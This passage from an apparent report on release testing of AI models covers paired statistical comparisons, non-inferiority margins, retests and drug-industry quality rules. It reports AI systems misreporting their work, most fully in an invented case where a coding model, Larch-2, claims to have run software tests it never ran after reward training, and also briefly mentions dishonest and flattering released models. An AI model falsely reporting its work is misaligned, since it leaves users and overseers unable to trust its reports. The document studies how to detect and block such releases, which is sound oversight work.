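### Testing both models on the same prompts

The calculation so far treats the two models as if each had taken a different exam. When they answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt, which is more precise. Miller gives the variance of the difference between models *A* and *B* as

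Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. A prompt that both models fail raises both failure rates but is no evidence of which model is worse.

With pass-or-fail grades, only prompts that one model passes and the other fails affect the measured difference. Let *b* be the share of prompts that only the candidate fails, *c* the share that only the incumbent fails, and *n* the number of prompts. The worsening is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*). Suppose both models fail on the same 8 percent of the 596 prompts, so that *b* is 5 percent and *c* is 3 percent. The standard error falls from 1.9 to 1.2 points, and the worst plausible drop falls from 5.1 to 3.9. GPT-5.4 Thinking would still fail a test with a 3-point margin, but by 0.9 points instead of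 2.1.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures the benefit of comparing models prompt by prompt, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired variance was about *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is one model's success rate. That is half the unpaired variance for two models of similar ability, so the developer would need about 725 prompts instead of 1,450. The only extra requirement is to keep the results for each prompt.

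Pairing also makes repeated answers to the same prompt more useful. For a single model they often add little, because the choice of prompts causes most of the uncertainty. Pairing cancels much of that uncertainty and leaves mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for models that answer about half of them correctly. Without pairing or averaging, two models have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Either method alone lowers that threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

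Pairing the two models' results by prompt is still necessary when several answers to each prompt are averaged. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a safety test with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt from each model. It notes that more answers reduce the randomness from generation but not the variation between prompts. The analysis also has to keep all the answers to a prompt together, or it loses the benefit of pairing.

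OpenAI already averages 20 answers, so a paired analysis of its Model Spec results could be far more precise. If the standard error were three to six times smaller, as in the HumanEval example, the worst plausible drop would be about 2.5 to 3 points, and GPT-5.4 Thinking might pass. But the detailed examples come from coding and mathematics, and two models' scores may be less correlated across ethical prompts.

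### Statistical significance in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI pairs its results in at least some of its safety tests, but interprets them in line with the no-detected-harm rule. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, using an exact McNemar test. This test counts the prompts on which only one of the two models fails and checks whether those failures are split more unevenly between the models than chance would usually produce. OpenAI calls two models "comparable" if the difference is not statistically significant.

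GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor in six of eight categories. The table gives the share of safe responses for five of them, along with older models' scores on the same test.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Significant fall from GPT-5.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
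| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Extremism | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 94.3% | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% | No |

The score for hate fell by 7.7 points but counts as comparable, while the score for sexual content fell by only 5.1 points and counts as a regression. Significance depends on the size of the fall, the number of prompts and how often the models disagree. A non-inferiority test with a margin of, for example, 3 points would have failed the model on hate, because the measured fall alone exceeds the margin.

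The last row shows drift across three releases. The score fell each time, by more than 11 points in total, but the significance test did not flag the latest drop.

The prompts are hard, and OpenAI ran them without the extra safeguards in its products, so real users would see far fewer failures. The card does not present the McNemar test as the only basis for the release decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite the two statistically significant drops, with a separate safeguard against graphic sexual content and further protections for users it believes to be under 18.

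The same reasoning appears in other cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes regressions on graphic violence and violent crime as having "low statistical significance". In the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, OpenAI says that a regression on hateful content in tests with images is not statistically significant. Neither statement shows that the regressions were small enough to accept.

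OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes more care. For its simulation of real use, OpenAI loosened the significance threshold to a 10 percent false alarm rate and did not correct for the number of categories. Both choices make harm easier to detect. The test flagged a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and OpenAI accepted the rise because the absolute rate was low. That is a reasonable argument for an absolute limit, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the limit beforehand.

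### When every slice has to pass

A specification may set limits for many slices, which are predefined subsets of situations such as one language, topic or group of users. Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run many, because one is likely to succeed by luck. By that reasoning, a developer with 32 slices might need to make each non-inferiority test 32 times stricter.

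If a candidate must pass a test in every slice, the tests don't need a stricter significance level to account for the number of slices. Suppose the candidate is unacceptably worse in Swahili. A valid test at the 5 percent level gives it at most a 5 percent chance of passing in Swahili, and requiring it to pass 31 other tests can only lower its chance of release. This holds even if the results for different slices are related.

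The requirement makes it harder for good candidates to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated both effects with 20,000 trials per setting and a 2-point margin. Their harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse in one slice and 8 points better in all the others. Their safe candidate was 1 point better in every slice.

| Slices | Harmful model passes no detected harm | Harmful model passes non-inferiority | Safe model passes non-inferiority |
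|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 24% |

These results used 512 examples per slice. With 32 slices, the harmful model passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent for the non-inferiority rule. The pass rate under the no-detected-harm rule rises with the number of slices because of the usual correction for multiple tests. The correction limits false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect, so more harmful models pass a rule that blocks a release only when harm is detected.

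The 99.7 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because the harmful model exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points and no test of that size could reliably detect such a small excess. The earlier example, with a model 20 points worse, is better evidence that the no-detected-harm rule is dangerous. The simulation does establish that the non-inferiority rule's guarantee holds even at the edge of the margin.

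The safe model's chance of passing falls to 24 percent because it must pass on all 32 slices, and chance errors could make it fail on any of them. With 2,048 examples per slice, its pass rate rounded to 100 percent. Making each slice's test 32 times stricter would have reduced its chance of passing with 512 examples per slice to almost zero. The safe model also passes more often when slices share chance errors. When the simulated slices shared all their chance errors, it passed 96 percent of the time, even with 32 slices.

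A developer should therefore add slices sparingly and give each one enough prompts. But it should not drop every slice that is expensive to test, because those may include the languages in which safety is weakest.

### Choosing among many checkpoints

Testing many models requires a correction for the number of tests when the developer can release any model that passes. Training produces many checkpoints, and a developer might test a hundred of them and release whichever one passes. Each bad checkpoint has only a small chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes grows with the number tested.

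Zhang and colleagues simulated libraries of candidates that were all 2.05 points worse than the incumbent, just over the 2-point margin. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates, which lowered the limit for each from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, reduced the share of trials with a pass to 3.0 percent.

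The simulation treated chance variation as independent across candidates. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run behave alike and would tend to pass or fail together, so the real inflation would probably be smaller. It would still be large enough to undermine a limit meant to hold 95 percent of the time.

The correction requires many more prompts. In the Model Spec example, a 0.05 percent limit would raise the number from 1,450 to about 4,000 per model. A less demanding method is to divide the prompts into a development set and a test set. The developer compares checkpoints on the development set as often as it likes, picks one and freezes it. It then tests that checkpoint once on the test set, which it did not use to make the choice. No correction is necessary because the developer runs the final test on only one candidate.

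If the developer wants to consider several candidates, it can fix their order beforehand and test them one at a time, stopping at the first failure. This also keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent, but if the first candidate fails, the others can't be tested. Under either method, a developer that adjusts a failed candidate and retests it on the same prompts is again giving itself extra chances to pass by luck.

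### A long series of updates

Even if every comparison is sound, errors can build up over many updates. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied systems that improve by repeatedly rewriting their own instructions, with a rule to decide which rewrites to adopt. The experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem.

In one experiment, Hamm and Zhang varied the minimum gain in average score that a new version had to show. They call this gain a margin, but it is nearly the opposite of a non-inferiority margin because it requires an improvement instead of allowing a loss. They started with a prompt that was already good, so most rewrites offered little improvement, and the system made 100 decisions in each run.

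| Minimum gain | Runs in which the average fell by over 2 points | Accepted rewrites per run | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 12.0 | 3.7 points |
| 1 standard error | 0 of 10 | 3.9 | 3.4 points |
| 2 standard errors | 0 of 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 points |

When no minimum gain was required, 54 of the 120 accepted rewrites brought no real gain, because a lucky measurement was enough for acceptance. Requiring a gain of one standard error stopped the falls while barely slowing progress. Requiring two slowed progress considerably, and two of the ten runs accepted no rewrites. For model releases, this supports requiring a clear benefit before replacing the incumbent, as well as evidence that the candidate's conduct is no worse.

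A rising average did not prevent losses in individual skills. In another experiment, Hamm and Zhang used two rules based only on the average. In 13 of 30 runs, a version in use scored more than 20 points below the starting level on one type of problem. One rewrite raised the average from 39 to 61 percent while simple geometry fell from 29 to 8 percent. These losses had all disappeared by the end of the runs, so testing only the final version would have missed all 13. When the rule also compared each skill with its starting level or its best level so far, no run had such a loss.

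Comparing each skill with the incumbent also prevented such losses in all 15 runs of that experiment, but each run accepted only about four rewrites. In longer simulations where improvements often harmed other skills, 20 to 58 percent of runs using the incumbent comparison lost a skill, compared with under 1 percent of runs using the fixed standards. The same drift occurs in drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. The experiments concern arithmetic and prompt changes, so they do not show how fast honesty would drift between model releases.

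### What it costs to reject a good model

There is evidence that non-inferiority testing blocks good models. Zhang and colleagues ran their full procedure ten times on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice and a margin of 3 points. Every run ended with the incumbent still in service, including five in which the candidates were on average slightly more accurate overall.

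The trouble was a lack of data. With about 36 test examples per digit, the allowance for chance was 41 points, so a candidate had to score roughly 38 points better than the incumbent to pass. Even a perfect candidate could not do that on typical digits, where the incumbent was already right more than 90 percent of the time. Getting the allowance below 3 points would take about 6,700 examples per digit.

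Part of the difficulty came from the formula, which holds for any set of scores and therefore assumes that they vary as much as possible. Hamm and Zhang had the same problem. With similar guarantees and 100 examples per skill, their rule required a gain of 19 points and accepted one rewrite in 18,000 simulated runs.

A paired test that uses the observed disagreements is less demanding. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 8 percent of prompts, the margin is 3 points and there are 32 independent slices. By the usual approximation, about 1,500 prompts per slice would give the candidate an 80 percent chance of passing all 32. The total of 48,000 prompts is small compared with the 1.3 million conversations that OpenAI analysed for its deployment simulation, but it is a lot if people have to write the prompts or grade the answers. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that developers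 can certify language models this way at a realistic cost.

Stopping a test early can reduce the number of examples it needs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated decisions to replace a model only if the new one was at least 2 points better. Checking the evidence as it came in, with a method designed for repeated checks, required on average 63 percent of the examples that a fixed test used.

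When a good candidate fails, users keep the incumbent, so the main harm is delay. After dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took seven weeks to make its next attempt. During such a delay, the company loses revenue and users go without a more capable model. In return, both avoid some releases that would have been harmful and hard to undo.

Delay is more serious when the incumbent is flawed. Suppose a product handles 100,000 conversations about self-harm a day, and the incumbent fails in 2 percent of them and the candidate in 1 percent. Each day of delay then means 1,000 failures that the candidate would have avoided, or 49,000 over seven weeks.

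The non-inferiority test on self-harm is unlikely to block this candidate, because a real improvement puts its true performance further from the margin. In the Model Spec example, the test would need about 360 prompts instead of 1,450 if the candidate were truly 3 points better. The candidate is more likely to fail on an unrelated slice where it is only as good as the incumbent and the test has few prompts.

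A developer can write an exception into the specification in advance for cases where the incumbent is itself flawed. For example, if the incumbent breaches an absolute limit on a critical behaviour, a candidate that clearly fixes the problem could be allowed a wider margin on minor behaviours such as overpraising a poem. Sometimes an earlier version is a better fallback than either model, as in April 2025, when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o.

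## Investigating a failed result, retesting and deciding

When a candidate fails a test, the model may be bad, the test may have gone wrong, or the sample may have been unlucky. Drug makers face the same uncertainty when a batch produces an out-of-specification result, meaning one outside its acceptance limit. According to BioPharm International, 5 percent of tests could plausibly fall outside the limits even when the product is good. If a model specification has 32 independent slices, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, 81 percent of good candidates will fail at least one slice. The developer then has to work out which failures are real, under pressure from people waiting for the release to conclude that none are.

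US regulations require a drug maker to investigate every out-of-specification result, even if it has already decided to reject the batch. Under FDA's guidance, revised in May 2022, the maker first looks for a laboratory error. If it finds none, it investigates production and may run more tests under rules it wrote beforehand.

### The Barr case

Many of these rules go back to *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc., et al*, which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided in 1993. FDA inspectors had repeatedly criticised how Barr, a generic drug maker, handled failed tests, and the government asked the court to order the company to suspend, recall or revamp many of its products.

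If Barr's laboratory could not explain a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average passed too. With a lower limit of 90 percent, a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 could be released. The government held that a single unexplained failure was enough to reject a batch. One of its experts applied this even to one bad tablet in a million.

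Judge Wolin rejected both positions. He called the government's approach "extreme" but also ruled that Barr could not rely on two passes out of three. An FDA inspector had testified that even five passes out of six would not be enough to dismiss a failure, though seven out of eight might be. The court issued an injunction and gave Barr a year to complete studies showing that its manufacturing processes worked, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

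Drug makers still argue about how many retests to run. Torbeck concludes in *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion* that seven out of eight "may be as good as any".

### Checking for a measurement error

The FDA wants the laboratory check to start promptly, if possible before anyone discards the tested solutions. The supervisor discusses the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference standards. The laboratory can also rerun the same solution. If the reading changes, the instrument is probably at fault.

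The laboratory can invalidate a failed result only if it documents an event that could reasonably have caused the failure. FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or care.

For a model, the retained sample is the saved transcript. For every test conversation, a developer should keep the prompt, system prompt, settings, tool outputs, answer, grader's verdict and the identity of the checkpoint tested. Another grader can then judge the same answer without rerunning the model.

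In model testing, the equivalent of laboratory error is a fault in the grader or in the harness, the software that runs the test. A grader might mark a lie told by a character in a short story as dishonesty by the model. A harness might load the wrong system prompt, cut answers short or lose a tool's output. Two of xAI's published results for Grok 4.6 needed correcting.

Reading the answer alone may not be enough to find the fault. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) studied automatic release checks for a marketing assistant built on language models. On a sample of 60 cases, an AI judge and the automatic checks barely agreed (κ = 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which the judge could not detect from the text of the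 answer.

FDA also says analysts should not finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result. Likewise, an engineer who notices halfway through a run that the system prompt is wrong should stop the run. Otherwise, the developer could keep the result if the model passes and blame the prompt if it fails.

Reviewers who check only the conversations that the grader failed will tend to undercount failures. Suppose a model truly fails in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader catches 15 of these and wrongly flags 10 good answers. Checking only the 25 flagged conversations would remove the 10 false alarms but miss the other 5 failures, so reviewers would report 15. With a limit of 18, the model would pass, although its true count is 20. Reviewers therefore also need to regrade a random sample of the passes, and ideally all of them.

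### Investigating production

If the laboratory finds no error, the quality unit leads a full investigation involving every department that could be responsible. The unit records why it is investigating, which manufacturing steps could have caused the problem, what the production records show, whether the problem has happened before and what the firm did about it. The investigation must also cover other batches that might have the same fault. If one of those batches is of an approved drug, is already on sale and fails its specification, the firm must alert FDA within three working days.

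The court in the Barr case distinguished operator errors from process errors. Leaving out an ingredient is an operator error, and probably affects one batch. Specifying too short a mixing time in the recipe is a process error, and puts every batch at risk even when the staff follow the recipe perfectly.

The same distinction is useful for models. An engineer might load the wrong training file, or a reward signal might favour flattery while working as designed. The reward signal is the more worrying cause, because it could affect every model trained with it. A developer that finds such a fault should test those other models, including any already in use.

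Finding the cause is probably harder for a model than for a drug, because several training changes can combine to cause a problem, as they apparently did in the GPT-4o update. A developer can test checkpoints saved at successive stages of training, which takes fairly little compute but shows only the stage at which the behaviour appeared. Retraining the model without a suspected change gives better evidence of the cause but can take far more compute.

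Some investigations will therefore end without an explanation. FDA's rule in such cases is to still give the failed result full consideration in the release decision. Likewise, being unable to explain why a model lied is not a reason for its developer to ignore the lies.

### Retests and resamples

A drug laboratory retests by measuring another portion of the original sample, and resamples by testing different units from the batch. FDA supports retesting to check for a suspected instrument fault or handling mistake, often with another analyst who is at least as experienced as the first. Resampling requires evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch. The court rejected Barr's practice of automatically taking new samples when its averages failed.

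For a model, a retest means generating new answers to the same prompts from the same frozen weights, which helps to show whether the result depended on chance in the model's answers. A resample means drawing new prompts from the same population, and it helps to show whether the result depended on the choice of prompts.

A passing retest is much weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. A well-mixed powder has one true drug content, so if two measurements differ widely, at least one is wrong. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a grader marks three of ten answers as lies, all ten grades may be correct, so the seven honest answers do not show that the other three were misgraded.

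A fair retest has to repeat the whole set of prompts, because repeating only the failed ones can make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of failing each of 100 prompts. It fails about ten of them, and when the developer runs those ten again, about nine pass. The model still fails 10 percent of the time, so the nine passes don't show that the original failures were flukes.

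A model tends to fail the same prompts again, so a developer that wants to pass is more likely to do so by chance if it retests with new prompts than if it samples new answers to the old ones. The written procedure should therefore specify what evidence justifies drawing new prompts, and someone outside the product team should draw them.

### Testing into compliance

FDA inspectors found that some firms repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures without a scientific reason. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific and objectionable.

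If a model has a 20 percent chance of passing a test, the chance that it fails five independent tests in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. It therefore has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of passing one test | At least one pass in 2 tries | In 5 tries | In 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
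| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

A test meant to pass only 5 percent of unacceptable models will pass 40 percent of them if the developer gets ten attempts, each with a fresh random sample of prompts. If the prompts stay the same, the results are correlated, so lucky passes are less common.

FDA's remedy is to set the maximum number of retests in advance, in writing, and not to change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory when testing ends, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. If the laboratory has found no error, it cannot replace the failing result with a passing one. It must report every result, and the quality unit must consider them all.

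If a model had to pass seven retests in a row after an initial failure, a bad model with a 20 percent chance of passing each one would pass all seven about once in 78,000 attempts. But a good model with a 92 percent chance of passing each one would pass all seven only 56 percent of the time, so the rule would reject almost half of the good models that failed once.

AI developers are probably more tempted than drug makers to rerun a failed test. A rerun uses up none of the product and may take only an hour, and an engineer can do one without thinking of it as a retest, perhaps after adjusting a setting. The harness could automatically log every run against the checkpoint, including abandoned runs, and the release report could give the total, so that readers can at least see when a pass came on the sixth attempt.

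### Averages and outliers

FDA gives two examples in which the average hides a problem. In both, the limits are 90 and 110 percent.

| First result | Retests | Average | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 90, 91 | 90 | The retests tend to confirm the failure |
| 80 | 85, 105 | 90 | The results vary too much to be reliable |

Both sets of results average exactly 90, the limit, so both technically pass. With 89, 90 and 91, the true value could easily be a little below 90, because the close agreement suggests that the first result, which was below the limit, was accurate. With 80, 85 and 105, the laboratory has learned very little about the drug and should probably doubt its test. FDA tells firms to judge the individual results in both cases.

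A developer cannot avoid averages, because a failure rate is an average over conversations. The FDA allows averaging if the written method specifies beforehand how many measurements make up one result and how much they may differ. OpenAI averages 20 answers to each prompt in its Model Spec test, which could meet that condition. A developer who adds three more runs because the first one failed, and then averages all four, could not meet it.

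Passing retests can outweigh an unexplained failure. In another of FDA's examples, the first result is 89.5, under the limit of 90, and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, but nothing unusual happened in production, the process has a good history, and the other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then reasonably release the batch.

The retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first result is nearly 90 standard deviations below their average. That gap is too large to be ordinary variation, so something must have gone wrong with the first measurement, though nobody found the cause.

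For a model, the equivalent might be 60 failures in one run of 500 conversations, followed by seven full runs with zero or one failure each. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so the first run probably used the wrong settings. If the first run instead had four failures and the next seven had between one and three each, the difference would be ordinary chance variation, and the developer should count the first run with the rest.

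The FDA does not let firms invalidate a chemical result only because it is a statistical outlier. It also rules out outlier tests when the purpose is to measure variation between tablets, since an unusual reading may be an accurate measurement of a bad tablet. One appalling conversation among 500 good ones is much more like a bad tablet than a measurement error. A developer can exclude it from the results if the test harness sent the prompt to the wrong model, but not because it is unusual.

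### Stages fixed in advance

Extra testing after a poor first result is legitimate if the original plan includes it. For example, the US Pharmacopeia's dissolution test, chapter 711, measures how much of the drug in a tablet dissolves within a set time. The test has up to three stages, and its limits depend on *Q*, the required amount (general limits in the copy of chapter 711 on DrugFuture). EDQM, which publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, gives a worked example with *Q* at 75 percent.

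| Stage | Tablets tested so far | Limit on the average | Limit on single tablets when *Q* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6 | None | All at least 80% (*Q* + 5) |
| S2 | 12 | At least 75% | None below 60% (*Q* − 15) |
| S3 | 24 | At least 75% | At most two below 60%, none below 50% (*Q* − 25) |

A batch passes if it meets the limits at any stage, and fails if it still misses them at S3. Results carry over from one stage to the next, so the first six tablets still count in the average of 24. If one of those six dissolved by only 45 percent, the batch will fail regardless of later results.

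A developer can plan the test of a model in the same way. Take the earlier plan of 500 conversations with at most two failures, where 0.2 percent is a good failure rate and 1 percent is a bad one. A two-stage version might work like this:

- With zero or one failure in the first 500 conversations, the candidate passes.
- With five or more, it fails.
- With two, three or four, the developer tests another 500, and the candidate passes if it has at most four failures in all 1,000.

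| Plan | Good model passes | Bad model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 500 | 92% | 12% |
| The same test, up to five attempts | over 99.9% | 48% |
| Two planned stages | 96% | 6% |

The two-stage plan is better than the single test for both models. It needs about 630 conversations on average for the good model and 700 for the bad one, because many candidates pass or fail at the first stage. A fixed test with similar risks would need about 920. Unplanned attempts also raise the good model's chance of release, but they quadruple the bad model's chance.

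Some developers may prefer to have people examine the uncertain cases. In Maiorano's system, a build that meets every threshold goes ahead, one that falls below 70 percent of any threshold fails, and anything in between waits for the engineering team to review it. The system rejected two builds in 38 runs. But its safety threshold is a 95 percent pass rate, so it would automatically reject a build on safety only if the pass rate fell below 66.5 percent. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would go to the engineers who built it, and they could decide to release it. For honesty or self-harm, the uncertain range should be much narrower, and developers should specify in the plan what evidence could justify release.

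### Retraining after a failure

Drug makers can sometimes reprocess a rejected batch, for example by mixing a powder again. The court in the Barr case allowed occasional remixing but said a frequent need for it often means the process is invalid. A frequent need for remixing also casts doubt on the batches that passed without it. A developer that has to correct the same behaviour in candidate after candidate should likewise suspect its training method, even when a candidate passes.

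Retraining has no close equivalent in drug making, because it can change behaviour unrelated to the failure. A model trained to stop lying about its work might start refusing harmless requests more often. The developer therefore has to run every test in the specification on the new checkpoint, not just the failed test.

Each new candidate also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If five successive candidates all have the bad failure rate of 1 percent, there is a 25 percent chance that at least one passes the two-stage plan. The same problem arises when a developer chooses among many checkpoints. Developers should therefore report how many candidates they rejected before the one they released, and could require stronger evidence after several failures.

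A retest can also become invalid because a model, unlike a tablet in a laboratory, can learn the answers to the prompts it failed. If the developer trains it on those prompts, a pass may mean only that it memorised them. Training on close paraphrases causes much the same problem. Engineers who only read the failed transcripts may still write training examples that resemble them.

The investigators need to read the transcripts to find the cause, so the developer should no longer treat the prompts as an unseen test. It can hold back another set for the next candidate and give the training team a description of the fault instead of the prompts. The old failures are still useful for checking whether a known problem has returned. Maiorano's system adds scenarios from held and rejected builds to its test set, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios during the study. The success rate fell slightly as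 the set became harder, so a developer comparing failure rates over time needs to run both models on the same version of the test set.

### An invented failure, from result to decision

In this invented example, a company is testing Larch-2, a coding model that would replace Larch-1. One item in the specification covers false reports, where the model reports software tests it never ran. The company classifies these as major failures and uses the two-stage plan above. Larch-2 makes nine false reports in the first 500 tasks, well over the four at which the plan would allow a second stage.

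The evaluation team saves the transcripts and checks the harness. It finds that a logging fault left out 11 software tests that Larch-2 had run. Two of the missing tests led to tasks being graded as failures, and the other nine were in tasks that Larch-2 passed. The team invalidates all 11 results, repairs the fault and reruns those tasks, with no failures. A second grader then reads all 500 transcripts, and people settle the disagreements between the graders, which leaves seven failures. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.2 percent would produce seven or more failures in fewer than one in 10,000 evaluations of 500 transcripts.

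The company's written procedure allows one full retest by a different team to help with the investigation. The retest produces six failures, four of them on the same tasks as before. The product manager points out that three of the original failures did not recur. But two new tasks failed, so the failure rate has hardly changed, and the retest confirms the original result.

In all nine tasks that failed in either run, software tests took more than ten minutes and timed out. Checkpoints from earlier in training show that the false reports began after a stage that rewarded the model for finishing tasks. Larch-1 makes one false report on the same 500 tasks. The company also sells a smaller model, Larch Mini, trained with the same reward, so the quality unit orders a test of that model too.

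The product manager asks for a new sample, arguing that slow software tests are rare in practice. The quality unit refuses because, according to the records, these tests made up 15 percent of the sample and 14 percent of real use, which gives no evidence that the sample was unrepresentative. The manager then points out that Larch-2 finishes 12 percent more tasks than Larch-1, but the specification doesn't allow such gains to offset major failures. The quality unit rejects Larch-2, and customers keep Larch-1.

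The engineers change the reward and train Larch-3 without seeing the test tasks. Larch-3 makes two false reports in 500 new tasks and one in the next 500, and the total of three is within the limit of four. It still has to pass the rest of the specification, and the report on Larch-3 has to mention Larch-2's failure.

### Who can reject a release

The invented company's quality unit could refuse the product manager because the decision belonged to the unit. Drug makers have to work this way under eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (section 211.22), which gives the unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject drug products. The unit must also approve or reject any specification that affects a drug's quality, so the production department cannot loosen a limit by itself when a batch fails. The firm must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and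 follow them.

The unit's staff work for the company, but they are independent of production because they have the authority to reject a batch without the production manager's agreement. The section does not use the word "independent", and it gives nobody the power to overrule them. When a failure remains unexplained, FDA tells the unit to err on the side of caution.

No US federal law requires AI developers to have a similar unit. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above its own limit. Poor safety results can stop a release, as they did when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI could have released it anyway. A developer could give up some of that freedom by appointing a release officer who reports to the board instead of the head of product. If the board alone could overrule the officer and had to publish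 its reasons, an override would be embarrassing.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set dates in January for board reviews. An auditor might notice that a company ran a failed test six times, but would need the authority to reject the model to stop its release.

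The federal government asks companies to let it see powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (August 2026). The testing framework is voluntary, and the White House had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

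| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

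None of these proposals is law. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026. The proposals also mainly target dangerous models, so companies would still make the release decision for most value regressions. For example, a regulator would probably not block a candidate that had only become more flattering unless it had written a standard for flattery.

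## When the test changes: graders, written standards and recognised tests

A candidate can look better or worse than the incumbent because the test has changed. The developer may have replaced the grader, altered the scoring rule or rewritten the ethical standard, or the new model may recognise a test that the old one did not. Drug makers have rules for changing a laboratory method, and several of those rules would also work for model tests.

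### What drug makers require of a test method

EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*, a guideline in force since June 2024, explains how to validate new or revised methods for testing drugs before release. The properties to check include accuracy and precision. Accuracy is how close a measurement comes to an accepted true or reference value, according to a definition quoted in comments EMA received on the guideline. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree.

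Laboratories also measure a reference standard, a sample whose content they already know, alongside the batch. If a standard containing 100 milligrams of the drug reads 97, the test is inaccurate and the laboratory should not trust its reading of the batch either.

When a drug maker changes a test method, it runs a bridging study to compare the new method with the existing one, according to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society. It might measure the same tablets both ways. If the new method reads 2 points higher, a 2-point rise at the changeover comes from the method, not the drug. ISPE adds that a change can take years if regulators in several regions must approve it first. *The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* (2025) describes a faster route, in which the maker and the regulator agree beforehand on the conditions for changing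 a method.

The nearest thing to a reference standard for a model test is a set of answers that people have already judged. It is weaker than a laboratory standard because people disagree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts judged the same 270 responses and reached a κ of 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement. No laboratory would accept a reference sample with such uncertain content, but there may be nothing better for ethical judgements.

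### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss real failures and flag good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. The failure rate it reports is therefore

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

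true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, so it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers.

| True failure rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 0.5% | 1.45% |
| 1% | 1.89% |
| 20% | 18.8% |

With a limit of 1 percent, this grader would reject a model whose true failure rate is 0.1 percent. Even a perfect model would pass only about half the time. When failures are rare, nearly all answers are good, so a small false-alarm rate produces more flags than real failures do. Above a true failure rate of about 9 percent, misses outnumber false alarms and the grader undercounts failures.

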